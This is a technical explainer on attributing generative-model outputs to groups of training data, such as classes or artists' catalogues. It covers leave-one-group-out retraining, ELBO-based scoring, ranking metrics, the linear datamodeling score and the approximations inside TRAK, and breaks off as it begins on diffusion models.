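# Attributing model outputs to groups of training data: why per-example methods such as TRAK and D-TRAK fall short

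## What it means to attribute an output to a group of training data

Training data attribution estimates how much given training data contributed to a model's output or behaviour. Its uses include choosing better training data, tracing the facts in a chatbot's answer and paying the people whose work went into a model. Most methods score each training example individually (Deng, Hu et al., *A Survey of Data Attribution*, 2025), and TRAK and D-TRAK are two of them. But people who want to know where an output came from often want to trace it to a group of examples, such as an artist's works, a supplier's files or a class of objects.

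Suppose a model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset of small photographs in ten classes, including deer, horses, ships and trucks, generates a new picture, and we want to know which class's training images influenced the picture most. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) studied this case with 2,048 pictures generated by a diffusion model. Such a model learns to predict the random noise added to training images at many strengths, then generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. The model used no text prompt or class label, so nobody could infer the answer from the request.

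A model can depend on training images that look rather different from its output, so resemblance is an imperfect guide to attribution. A generated deer may depend partly on horse photographs, since both classes contain long legs, brown hides and grass. Still, attributing a picture to the class it most resembles takes little compute and is often sensible. Software can do this with image embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate network such as CLIP computes from pictures, so that pictures with similar content get similar lists. It picks the class whose embeddings are closest on average to that of the new picture.

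### Removing one image and removing the class

Researchers measure dependence by training a second model with the same recipe on everything except the data in question, then comparing how the two models differ on the same picture. This comparison is called the retraining counterfactual. Murata and colleagues stress that they use "counterfactual" in an operational sense, to mean a difference between two trained models, and make no claim about the causal history of one particular picture. They keep the generated picture fixed and measure how much better the full model accounts for it than the model trained without the class.

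The same comparison works for a single photograph, and the single-example version came first in statistics. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a 2022 survey, traces leave-one-out influence back to Cook and Weisberg, who called it case deletion diagnostics. Measuring it for every example in a training set of n examples takes n + 1 trained models. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, that is 50,001 models, while measuring the influence of each of the ten classes takes 11.

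We can ask how the horse picture would change if one particular photograph had been absent from the training data, or if all the horse photographs had been. The effect of removing the whole class can differ greatly from the sum of the effects of removing each photograph alone, for example when the class contains near-duplicates.

Suppose that 200 of the horse photographs are almost identical shots of one white horse, that no other photograph shows a white horse, and that the model generates a picture of a white horse. If we remove any one of the 200 and retrain, the model is about as likely to generate the picture as before, because the other 199 provide nearly the same information. Each photograph's individual effect is therefore correctly measured as close to zero. If we remove all 200 and retrain, the picture becomes far less likely, because the training data no longer contains any white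 horses.

Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, model training data as a collection of "modes", sets of interchangeable examples, and assume that the learner needs at least one example from each. Losing a whole mode carries a fixed penalty. If every mode has two or more members, the leave-one-out value of every example is exactly zero, however large that penalty is. The model is idealised, since one example rarely substitutes fully for its neighbours, and Bai and Zhi do not claim that real data fits it exactly. A drawn example in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) shows the same pattern. A small neural network separates several clusters of points, and the only point whose removal moves the boundary is alone in its cluster.

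The zeros arise because the duplicates remain when an example is removed, not because examples are scored one by one. Bai and Zhi also compute the Data Shapley value, which averages the benefit of adding an example over all the orders in which the data could arrive. In some orders, the example comes before all its duplicates and earns the full credit for its mode. If the mode has m members, each gets 1/m of that credit on average, and their scores add up to the full credit. Per-example scores can therefore give the right group total, at least in this simple setting, if they are based on comparisons in which the duplicates are also missing.

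Five thousand small effects can add up to a large one, but each is hard to measure because two neural networks trained on the same data already differ through random initial settings and the random order of the examples. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes a test with a small network and a data set on concrete, in which researchers left out single examples and retrained many times. The outputs varied so much from run to run that the effects of different removals looked almost alike. Averages over a very large number of runs revealed real but tiny differences. A near-zero result for one photograph may therefore mean that the photograph has substitutes, or only that its effect is too small to distinguish from the random variation between runs.

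Whether the near-duplicate problem arises depends on how the group was chosen. A random group is a set of examples picked by chance. Removing even a large one should change the model little, because the remaining data is much like the data removed. The members of a coherent group share something, such as a class, a style or a source. The horse photographs form a coherent group, and so does an artist's catalogue. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, point out that removing a coherent group can change a model substantially, and that a cluster of points may matter a great deal together even if no single point does.

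Coherent groups can also overlap. For example, a painting can belong to one group by style and another by owner. Murata and colleagues assume that every example belongs to exactly one group and leave overlaps to future work.

### Who needs an answer about groups

Payment is the most discussed use of attribution, and the contracts for it are appearing in music. Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews that STIM, the Swedish rights society representing 100,000 artists, had signed a licence with the start-up Songfox. Under the deal, an outside attribution tool, Sureel, is to trace AI-generated songs back to human works so that the artists receive revenue.

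Payments usually go to an artist or a label, but attribution is often measured for individual tracks. News coverage has confused the two. In early 2026 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei wrote that a new Sony technology could attribute, for example, 30% of a generated piece to the Beatles and 10% to Queen. Complete Music Update checked the research and found no such percentages (*Sony boffins say new tech can reveal what music went into the genAI blender*, 2026). The method gives a separate score to each of 115,000 training tracks, and turning those scores into shares for artists would require much more research.

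In *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) group training data by catalogue, because catalogues already divide it by who gets paid. They trained music generators, leaving out one catalogue at a time to measure its true contribution, and checked how closely existing attribution methods matched the result. In their audio test, with 22 catalogues, the attribution scores were so noisy that a fixed licence fee served nearly all creators better than a royalty based on them. Two methods could also rank creators similarly but give scores that differed by orders of magnitude. A ranking may be enough to identify the main source of a picture, but a royalty depends on the size of the scores. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) names compensation as a possible application, but acknowledges that its method learns only the ranking of training images and may lose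 how much each one mattered.

A copyright question about one work can involve a group of training items. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) proposes a criterion called near access-freeness, which requires that, for any prompt, the model's output distribution stay within a set distance of the output distribution of a "safe" model trained without access to the protected work. One way to build the safe model is to delete every training item that accesses the work. For a famous painting, that would presumably include reproductions and photographs as well as the original file. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still enable verbatim copying. Attribution scores are even weaker evidence. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that they do not by themselves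 establish copying or a right to compensation.

The remaining use is finding a faulty source of data. If a laboratory ran one batch of measurements badly, or one supplier labelled images carelessly, the engineer wants to know how the whole batch affected the model. Koh and colleagues studied MultiNLI, a collection of about 390,000 sentence pairs for testing whether a model can tell agreement from contradiction. Crowdworkers wrote the second sentence of each pair, and one worker wrote 35,000 of the examples. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict that worker's influence on the model's test performance. Workers who improved the model on some genres of text also tended to make it worse on others. The model was logistic regression on averaged word vectors, so the pattern may not hold for stronger models.

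### The influence function and the usual sum

Retraining for every example is impractical for most models. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought a shortcut from robust statistics into machine learning. Explaining it requires a few definitions. A training example z is one item of training data, here a photograph. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ fits that example, and training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimize the average loss over all n examples. A gradient, written ∇, lists how fast a quantity changes as each parameter changes. The curvature matrix H, also called the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, so it describes how sharply that loss rises when the parameters move away from θ̂ in any direction.

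The estimated effect of removing z is then

$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z;\hat\theta).$$

Here f is the quantity to explain, such as the loss on the generated picture, and θ̂ with the subscript −z stands for the parameters after retraining without z. The right-hand side is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient ∇ℓ(z; θ̂) represents the example's pull on the parameters, which disappears when the example is removed. An example that the model already fits almost perfectly has a small gradient and tends to get a small score. The inverse matrix H⁻¹ converts the removal of this pull into a change in the parameters. Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. Where those points constrain the parameters less, removing the same pull changes the parameters more. The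 gradient of f, transposed (⊤) so that the product is a single number, converts the change in the parameters into a change in f. The factor 1/n is the weight of one example in the average. If f is the loss on the picture, a positive result means that the model would fit the picture worse without z, so z helped to produce it.

The formula comes from changing the weight of z in the training loss by an infinitesimal amount, working out how the best parameters respond, and extrapolating that response linearly to the point where z has zero weight. One example among many thousands has little weight to begin with, so the extrapolation is short. Koh and Liang compared the estimates with actual retraining for a logistic regression model that classifies handwritten digits. The estimates closely matched the retraining results for the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on a test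 image.

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reaches it. Neither assumption holds for a large image generator. H may then have no usable inverse, so practitioners add a constant to its diagonal or replace it with an approximation that can be inverted. Deng and colleagues cite evidence that influence functions in deep networks approximate a different quantity from the leave-one-out effect. These weaknesses affect per-example scores even when the scores aren't used to attribute outputs to groups.

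A group is usually scored by adding up the scores of its members. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026), which concerns credit for data owners and curated collections, calls this the natural extension of single-example attribution, but says that the sum often drifts away from the real change as the group grows. Koh and colleagues note that, for a model's prediction or loss on a test example, the first-order estimate for a group does equal the sum of the estimates for its members. But this straight-line estimate has to extrapolate much further for a group, since a whole class is a tenth of CIFAR-10. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves for linear regression that removing all the copies of a duplicated example always has a larger effect than the single removals added together, even when each single effect is exact. For the white horse, the sum uses the same H for all 200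 photographs, and that H includes the resistance of the photographs being removed.

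## Building the reference answer by retraining, and scoring against it

Researchers check a summed estimate against the real effect of removing each group. They measure that effect by retraining the model without one group at a time and comparing each result with the full model, a procedure called leave-one-group-out (LOGO) retraining. On CIFAR-10, Murata and colleagues trained one diffusion model on all the data and ten more that each left out one class.

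Training usually runs for a fixed number of epochs, or passes through the data, but this would not train all eleven models equally because an epoch is shorter when a class is missing. With 256 images per update, a pass through 50,000 images takes about 195 updates and a pass through 45,000 takes about 176. Over the 2,400 epochs that Murata and colleagues used, the full model would have received about 47,000 more updates than each of the others, and might have fitted every picture better because it trained for longer. They therefore left a randomly chosen class out of each epoch of the full model's training, so that it received as many updates as the others but still saw all ten classes over the whole run.

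Retraining a large commercial-scale model from scratch is rarely affordable. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public text-to-image model, Murata and colleagues instead fine-tuned every model from the same pretrained parameters for 10,000 steps, either on all 60 artistic styles in the UnlearnCanvas data set or on 59 of them. This comparison measures only what the fine-tuning images added. If the original training data already contained Cubist paintings, a model fine-tuned without Cubism may still be able to imitate them.

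### Reducing two models to one number

To compare the two models, we need a quantity we can compute with both for the same output. For a classifier, it can be the loss on a test image. If retraining without the horse photographs raises that loss by 0.3, then 0.3 is the effect of those photographs on the prediction.

An unconditional diffusion model has no correct label to predict. The natural substitute is the log-likelihood, which measures how probable the model makes a given picture, but computing it for thousands of pictures is slow. Murata and colleagues use the ELBO (evidence lower bound), a quantity that never exceeds the log-likelihood and takes less work. The calculation adds noise to the picture in many small steps. At each step, a formula gives the correct distribution for the slightly cleaner version, using the original picture. The model has to predict that distribution from the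 noisy version alone. The smaller the total mismatch over all the steps, the higher the ELBO. The score of group k for a picture x is

$$\text{score}_k(x) = \mathrm{ELBO}(x;\theta_{\text{full}}) - \mathrm{ELBO}(x;\theta_{-k}),$$

where θ with the subscript −k stands for the parameters of the model trained without group k. A positive score means that the full model accounts for the picture better, so the group helped. Murata and colleagues evaluated every tenth of the 4,000 noise levels and gave all the models the same random noise, so that luck in the noise largely cancels in the subtraction. The full model's ELBO is also the same in all ten scores for a picture. The ranking of the classes therefore depends only on the ten reduced models, and the top class is the one whose absence leaves a model worst at accounting for the picture.

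The difference between two lower bounds may not equal the difference between the two log-likelihoods, because one bound may be further below its log-likelihood than the other. Murata and colleagues checked this by estimating the log-likelihoods directly with a slower method. Across all pictures and classes, the two kinds of difference had a correlation of 0.82. They gave the same top class for 68% of the 2,048 pictures. For the rest, the reference answer depends on how the same eleven models are compared, though the top class under one method usually ranked high under the other. The slower estimates have numerical noise, so the lower bounds don't account for all of the disagreement.

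### Noise from random seeds

The random variation between training runs, which depends on each run's random seed, affects the reference too. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, work out how much this lowers a method's apparent accuracy. They treat the output of a retrained model as the average output for that training set plus noise from the seed. The noise has no systematic relation to a method's predictions, so it adds nothing to their covariance with the outputs. But it does make the outputs vary more, and the correlation shrinks:

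$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

Here R is the number of seeds that the researchers average over for each training set, and λ is the variance of the seed noise divided by the variance of the real effects.

For a small image classifier trained on random halves of CIFAR-10, Vary and colleagues estimated λ at 3.43. A perfect method would then reach a correlation of only about 0.48 with one seed per half, and 0.77 with five seeds, a common choice. For two language models, λ was lower, at 0.19 and 0.39, so a perfect method would reach 0.92 and 0.85 with one seed. Both language models started from pretrained parameters, which probably made the seed matter less.

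Murata and colleagues trained only one model per group, so the ceiling for their experiment is unknown. Removing a whole class probably has a larger effect than exchanging one random half of the data for another, which would raise the ceiling, but this is a guess. If a method finds the reference's top class for 70% of the pictures, the misses on the other 30% may come from the method or from randomness in training. Testing more pictures doesn't solve this, because all 2,048 share the same ten reduced models. If the model trained without deer happened to turn out slightly worse, deer would get too much credit on many pictures at once. Training a second set of ten models with new seeds would show how often two such references agree. The likelihood check can't show this because it reused the same models.

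Researchers have done this kind of averaging for single examples, where the effects are smallest. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test with a small language model and 1,024 training sequences. For each of 50 seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the sequences and 50 models that each lacked one sequence, for a total of 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed shared their initial parameters and data order, which removes some noise from the difference between models. This pairing isn't essential, since the test on concrete data in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* didn't use it. Groups should need fewer runs. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) treats the seed-averaged effect as an average treatment effect, the quantity a clinical trial estimates, and notes that it is more stable for groups than for single examples.

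Vary and colleagues offer a remedy that takes less compute. They train at least twice on each subset, estimate the noise from the disagreement between runs, and subtract its contribution from the variance. The same correction could in principle work for LOGO, although ten groups would give only a rough estimate.

### What each measure rewards

Suppose that retraining ranks the ten classes for one picture in the order deer, horse, dog, cat, bird, frog, truck, automobile, airplane, ship. Hypothetical method A gets the last six places exactly right but moves deer from first to fourth. Hypothetical method B puts deer first and the other nine in reverse order. How the two methods compare depends heavily on which of the common measures is used.

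| Method | Ranking | Spearman | Top-1 | Reciprocal rank | NDCG@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | horse, dog, cat, deer, then the true order | 0.93 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| B | deer, then the other nine in reverse | −0.45 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

**Spearman correlation** compares the two entire rankings. For n groups without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a group's two ranks. Putting airplanes and ships in the wrong order at the bottom lowers the score as much as the same mistake at the top, even if their effects are so small that their order is mostly seed noise. Method A therefore scores 0.93 even though it misses the main source of the picture.

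**Top-1 agreement** is the share of pictures for which a method and the reference rank the same group first. Random guessing among ten groups scores 10% on average. Method A would score zero if it made the same mistake on every picture. Top-1 agreement penalises a method equally for choosing a group that almost tied for first and for choosing one that had no effect.

**Mean reciprocal rank (MRR)** is less strict. It takes the group that the reference puts first, finds its place in the method's ranking, and averages one divided by that place over all pictures. It ignores the order of the other groups. Methods that behave very differently can also get similar scores: one that always puts the right group second gets 0.50, and one that puts it first for half the pictures and last for the other half gets 0.55.

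**NDCG@3** (normalised discounted cumulative gain) scores the method's top three places. As Murata and colleagues define it, a class earns 2ʳ − 1 points, where r is 10 for the reference's top class, 9 for the next, and so on down to 1. The top three classes are worth 1,023, 511 and 255 points. The measure divides the points in second place by about 1.58 and those in third place by 2, adds the three results, and divides by the best possible total. The points depend only on rank, so a class that barely leads in the reference earns twice as much as the runner-up. Random rankings of ten classes average about 0.29, which is also the chance level for MRR. If the points were 10, 9, 8 and so on, random rankings would average about 0.60, so an NDCG value is hard to interpret without its chance level.

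Murata and colleagues also report Top-3 overlap, which is the share of the reference's top three groups that appear in the method's top three. Their other measure, rank-biased overlap, averages the overlap at every depth, with more weight near the top. With their settings, its maximum for ten groups is 0.65, not 1.

Spearman and Top-1 also conflict in practice. In the experiment with artistic styles, Murata and colleagues tested a method that makes the model forget the generated picture and then checks which training images the model fits worse. Its Spearman correlation with the reference was 0.147, compared with 0.117 for CLIP similarity. But it found the top style for only 4.7% of the pictures, while CLIP similarity found it for 33.8%. Guessing among the 16 styles would be right for 6.25%.

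None of these measures reflects the size of the effects, so researchers use **R²** for that. It is one minus the sum of squared prediction errors divided by the sum of squared deviations of the true effects from their mean. If three groups have true effects of 10, 20 and 30, and a method predicts 5, 10 and 15, Spearman is a perfect 1 but R² is −0.75, worse than predicting the mean of 20 for all three. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports R² beside Spearman because a good ranking can coexist with large errors in size. However, a few very large effects can dominate R². If only the shares matter, R² also penalizes the predictions above too heavily, because halving every effect leaves the shares unchanged.

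### The linear datamodeling score

Most published evaluations of TRAK and similar methods use a different reference. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which tests whether a method can predict the output of models trained on random parts of the data. The evaluator draws m random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ of the n training examples, each containing a fraction α of them, and trains a model on each. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the per-example scores τᵢ(x) of its members. The LDS for a query x is the Spearman correlation between the real outputs and these sums:

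$$\mathrm{LDS}(\tau,x)=\rho\Big(\big\{f(x;\theta(S_j))\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i(x)\big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big).$$

Here θ(Sⱼ) stands for the parameters after training on Sⱼ. The reported figure is an average over many queries. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) uses fairly typical settings, with α = 0.5 and 100 subsets, or 64 for diffusion models. Using few subsets biases this average. Vary and colleagues derive a correction, and on CIFAR-10 the corrected estimate with 32 subsets was as accurate as the uncorrected one with 96.

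Researchers, then, already test per-example methods on groups. Park and colleagues chose to sum the scores because most attribution methods already score groups that way, and an LDS evaluation with α = 0.5 tests sums over half the training set. The signal is also much stronger for groups than for single examples. In *dattri*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) found that on a small neural network for handwritten digits, no method predicted the effect of removing one example well, while TRAK averaged over 50 models had the best LDS. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) likewise reports that LDS drops sharply when each subset omits only one example.

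But the subsets are random, and random subsets of CIFAR-10 all have nearly the same composition. In a random half, each class keeps about 2,500 of its 5,000 photographs, usually within 70 either way. Of the 200 near-identical photographs of a white horse, about 100 remain in a typical half, and the chance that none remains is practically zero. A method that scores each of these photographs near zero predicts that they make almost no difference between one subset and another, which is correct for these subsets. The method can therefore have a high LDS and still be badly wrong about the effect of removing all 200, so a high LDS doesn't show that summed scores are accurate for coherent groups. A method with a low LDS may still rank classes well, because errors in individual scores may average out over 5,000 photographs.

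An evaluator can avoid this limitation by building the subsets from whole groups. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) adapts LDS in this way and gives an example in which any sum of group scores must fail. The model outputs 1 if its training data includes at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4, and outputs 0 otherwise. The four groups play equivalent roles, so a method that treats them alike gives every pair the same total score. But four of the six pairs produce an output of 1, and the other two, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, produce 0.

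### A reference that stays near the trained model

Retraining takes a lot of compute and gives noisy results, and some researchers doubt that it is the right standard for influence functions. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) compared influence estimates with retraining for several neural networks and traced most of the mismatch to three causes. A network retrained from random parameters can settle on a different solution. The constant added to the curvature matrix keeps the estimate close to the original parameters. And if the original training stopped early, retraining partly measures the effect of training for longer. These causes outweighed the errors from the linear approximation and from solving the equations inexactly.

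Bae and colleagues therefore proposed another reference, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It starts from the trained parameters θ̂ and looks for nearby parameters that fit the removed data worse. Choi and colleagues use a version for a group S:

$$\theta_{\text{PBRF}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i(\theta,\hat\theta)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}\ell(z_i;\theta)\;+\;\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2 .$$

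The first term penalises changes in the model's outputs on the training data. Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which measures the distance between the new and old outputs. For common losses, this term amounts to training on the old model's own predictions instead of the true labels. The second term rewards a higher loss on the removed group. The third keeps the parameters close to their old values, and γ sets its strength.

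Influence functions match the PBRF far better than they match retraining. For a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, the estimated effects of removing single examples correlated at −0.55 with retraining from scratch and 0.98 with the PBRF. For ResNet-20, a deeper network, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.81. The experiments removed only 20 examples and retrained once for each, so seed noise may explain part of the poor match with retraining. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the effect of retraining, and that the PBRF is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples.

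For attribution, agreement with the PBRF is weaker evidence than agreement with retraining. The influence function is the first-order approximation to the PBRF, so comparing the two tests only that approximation and, by design, leaves out the three larger causes of mismatch. The PBRF also starts from a model already trained on the group, whereas LOGO uses a model trained without it. This difference matters more for large groups. Bae and colleagues found that the gap between restarting from the trained parameters and restarting from scratch widened as they removed more data.

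The PBRF is still useful for research on groups. It removes all the members of a group together, so it can expose errors that come from adding up separate estimates, and it doesn't require a full retraining for each group. Choi and colleagues use it this way, with random groups of 1% to 30% of the training data. Their results show how well a method predicts the PBRF for random groups, but not how well it would predict retraining without a class.

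## How TRAK and D-TRAK score a single training example

TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel) scores a training example by approximating the neural network as a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no answer from a weighted sum of its inputs. A formula known since 1981 accurately estimates, with little computation, the effect of removing one example from a logistic regression. Park and colleagues apply this formula to their approximation of the network.

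### From a neural network to a logistic regression

TRAK needs an output function f, which is the number whose change it will predict. For a classifier, Park and colleagues use

$$f(z;\theta)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class of example z, so f is 0 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.99. The usual training loss, −log p, equals log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), which is the loss of a logistic regression with output f, however many classes there are. A ten-class problem therefore becomes a single yes-or-no problem of whether the model picks the correct class.

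TRAK then linearises the model at its trained parameters θ̂, which means replacing f with a straight-line approximation:

$$f(z;\theta)\approx f(z;\hat\theta)+\nabla f(z;\hat\theta)^{\top}(\theta-\hat\theta).$$

This approximation holds the gradients fixed, so it treats the network as a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients instead of pixels. In a real network, the gradients change as the parameters change. A network trained without the white horses might learn different features from the rest of the data, and the linearised model can't represent that. Park and colleagues note that features change quickly early in training, and that TRAK models only the later, steadier stage.

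Each gradient has one entry per parameter, often millions in total, which is too many for the next step. TRAK multiplies every gradient by a random matrix P to get a shorter vector, φ(z) = Pᵀ∇f(z; θ̂), with k entries. Park and colleagues used k = 20,000 for CIFAR-10. They justify this projection with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which implies that random projections approximately preserve inner products between vectors.

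TRAK can now estimate how much f(z) would fall if training example zᵢ were absent. The full formula for a logistic regression is

$$\frac{\phi(z)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}R\,\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z_i)}{1-h_i}\,(1-p_i),\qquad h_i=p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi(z_i)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}R\,\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z_i).$$

Each row of Φ is one training example's projected gradient, and R is a diagonal matrix with entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The product ΦᵀRΦ is the curvature matrix of the logistic regression, so the numerator has the same form as the influence function. The residual, 1 − pᵢ, is the probability the model gives to the wrong classes, so it increases the scores of examples the model fits poorly.

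The denominator accounts for the fact that removing an example also removes its contribution to the curvature. The leverage hᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly an example determines the model's fit at that example. If the training data contains 200 identical photographs, each has a leverage of at most 1/200, so the denominator barely changes their scores. The only photograph of a white horse might have a leverage of 0.9, in which case the denominator would make its score ten times larger.

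In practice, Park and colleagues drop both the denominator and R, which leaves

$$\tau_i(z)=\phi(z)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z_i)\,(1-p_i).$$

They base this choice on tests on CIFAR-2, the cat and dog images from CIFAR-10. The simplified formula had an LDS of 0.499, and restoring the denominator made no difference. Restoring R alone lowered the LDS to 0.403, and restoring both R and the denominator lowered it to 0.430. Dropping the residual lowered it to 0.391, and dropping the inverse matrix lowered it to 0.056.

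However, the LDS is a weak test of the denominator. The average leverage is k/n, which was 0.2 in these tests, so the denominator would raise a typical score by only about a quarter. A correction that is nearly the same for every example has almost no effect on a rank correlation based on sums of thousands of scores. A large error on a few unusual examples would also barely change it.

TRAK then averages over several models, each trained on a random half of the data. It averages the residuals and the rest of the formula separately, then multiplies the two averages. This smooths out differences between random seeds, and on CIFAR-2 it raised the LDS from about 0.1 with one model to about 0.5 with 100. Park and colleagues also chose random halves to handle duplicates better. If a photograph has a single duplicate, about half of the models trained on the photograph were trained without the duplicate,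 so the average includes cases in which the photograph matters. With 200 near-duplicates, about 100 remain in every half, and the averaging doesn't help.

TRAK can also apply a soft threshold, which moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to zero. This improved the LDS on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a data set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. On ImageNet, Park and colleagues kept only 1,000 nonzero scores for each test picture. That is suitable for finding the most important photographs, but when a class's effect consists of thousands of small contributions, it may delete most of the scores we want to add up.

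### The results in 2023

Park and colleagues compared TRAK with datamodels, TracIn and the ordinary influence function. Datamodels train thousands of models on random subsets of the training data and fit scores that predict their outputs. TracIn adds up inner products between the gradients of the training example and the test example at several points in training.

| Data set | Method | Models trained | Minutes on one GPU | LDS |
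|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRAK | 20 | 20 | 0.271 |
| CIFAR-10 | Datamodels | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.199 |
| CIFAR-10 | TracIn | 20 | 60 | 0.056 |
| CIFAR-10 | Influence function | 1 | 20,000 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet | TRAK | 100 | 2,920 | 0.188 |
| ImageNet | Datamodels | 30,000 | 525,000 | 0.145 |
| ImageNet | TracIn | 1 | 76 | 0.008 |
| ImageNet | Influence function | 20 | over 100,000 | 0.037 |

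TRAK was more than 100 times faster than datamodels on both data sets and still had a higher LDS, although datamodels can overtake it with more computing time. The comparison with influence functions is less clear because Park and colleagues computed those using only the gradients of the network's last layer. Using more layers made the calculation diverge or run out of memory. When they restricted TRAK to the last layer too, its LDS on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.413 to 0.120, with 100 models in both cases. Much of TRAK's lead over influence functions may therefore come from using gradients from the whole network.

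Even a score of 0.413 leaves a lot unexplained. Park and colleagues averaged five models for each random half of the training data, and Vary and colleagues' noise estimate implies that a perfect method would score about 0.77 in such a test.

TRAK did better at finding examples that matter a lot. In one experiment, Park and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on about 1.56 million short texts and chose 50 facts it had learned from them. They removed the 500 texts with the highest TRAK scores for each fact, 17,914 in total, and fine-tuned again. Accuracy on the 50 facts fell by 34 percentage points. It fell by only 10 points when they instead removed a similar number of texts that a search engine ranked as most similar to the facts. Removing the 10,780 texts that the data set's own annotations linked to the facts lowered accuracy by 12 points.

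### What the approximations preserve and lose

In February 2026, Tong, Zou and colleagues gave the first systematic theory of these errors in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*. They compare two extreme cases, a training example identical to the test example and one statistically independent of it. The identical example has a much larger true influence. They then work out how each step of TRAK changes the two influences.

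The error from the formula for removing one example becomes negligible relative to the influence as the data set grows. Linearisation is a bigger problem because its error is of the same order as the influence. The linearised model has the same best parameters as the network on the full data, but its curvature matrix leaves out how the gradients change, so the parameters move by a different amount when an example is removed. In a simulation with 200 parameters, linearisation made the influences of identical examples roughly 60% to 80% too large. It inflated the larger influences of independent examples by a similar factor, so the ranking changed little.

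Projection damages the ranking more. If the model has d parameters, projecting to k dimensions multiplies the influence of an identical example by roughly k/d, but that of an independent example by roughly √(k/d). Suppose k/d is 1/100 and the true influences are 100 for the identical example and 1 for the independent one. After projection they are about 1 and 0.1, so their ratio falls from 100 to 10.

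In the simulation, Tong and colleagues compared a weak influence among the identical examples (the 5th percentile) with a strong one among the independent examples (the 95th). The true ratio was 1.66. The estimated ratio was 1.42 when k was three quarters of d, 0.89 when k was a quarter of d, and 0.42 when k was a tenth of d. They conclude that TRAK doesn't preserve the exact ranking of training examples, but separates strong influences from weak ones if k is large enough. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. This fits the result with the 50 facts, where TRAK only had to find the most important texts. It is less reassuring for royalties, which depend on the size of the scores, or for classes whose effect comes from many small influences.

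The proofs assume fewer parameters than training examples, and image generators usually have far more. Hu, Hu and colleagues cover the projection step for such models in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (2026). They point out that the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma concerns distances and inner products, whereas TRAK also inverts a matrix after projecting. Directions with small curvature have a large effect on the inverse, and a projection can merge them with others.

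Hu and colleagues prove that a projection to k dimensions preserves all the scores exactly only if k is at least the rank of the curvature matrix. When a model has more parameters than training examples, this rank is typically close to n, the number of examples. If k is smaller than the rank, no fixed percentage bounds the error for every pair of examples. On CIFAR-10, k was 20,000 and n was 50,000.

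Adding a constant λ to the diagonal of the curvature matrix makes the requirement much easier to meet. The necessary k then depends on the effective dimension,

$$d_\lambda=\sum_j\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\lambda},$$

where the λⱼ are the curvatures in the matrix's main directions. Suppose that ten directions have a curvature of 99 and another 1,000 have a curvature of 0.01. The rank is 1,010, but with λ = 1 the effective dimension is only about 20.

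Even with this guarantee, a small score may consist mostly of error, because the guarantee limits the error to a fraction of the two examples' influence on themselves, not of the score between them. A new picture's gradient can also contain directions that no training gradient shares. These directions should have no effect on any score, but the projection mixes them with the others. Hu and colleagues call this leakage and show that it shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

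In practice, though, Park and colleagues found that the LDS rose and then fell as they increased k. They suspect that a small k acts as a form of regularisation.

### Carrying TRAK over to diffusion models

A diffusion model has no correct class, so it needs a different output function. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, began with the obvious candidate, the training loss:

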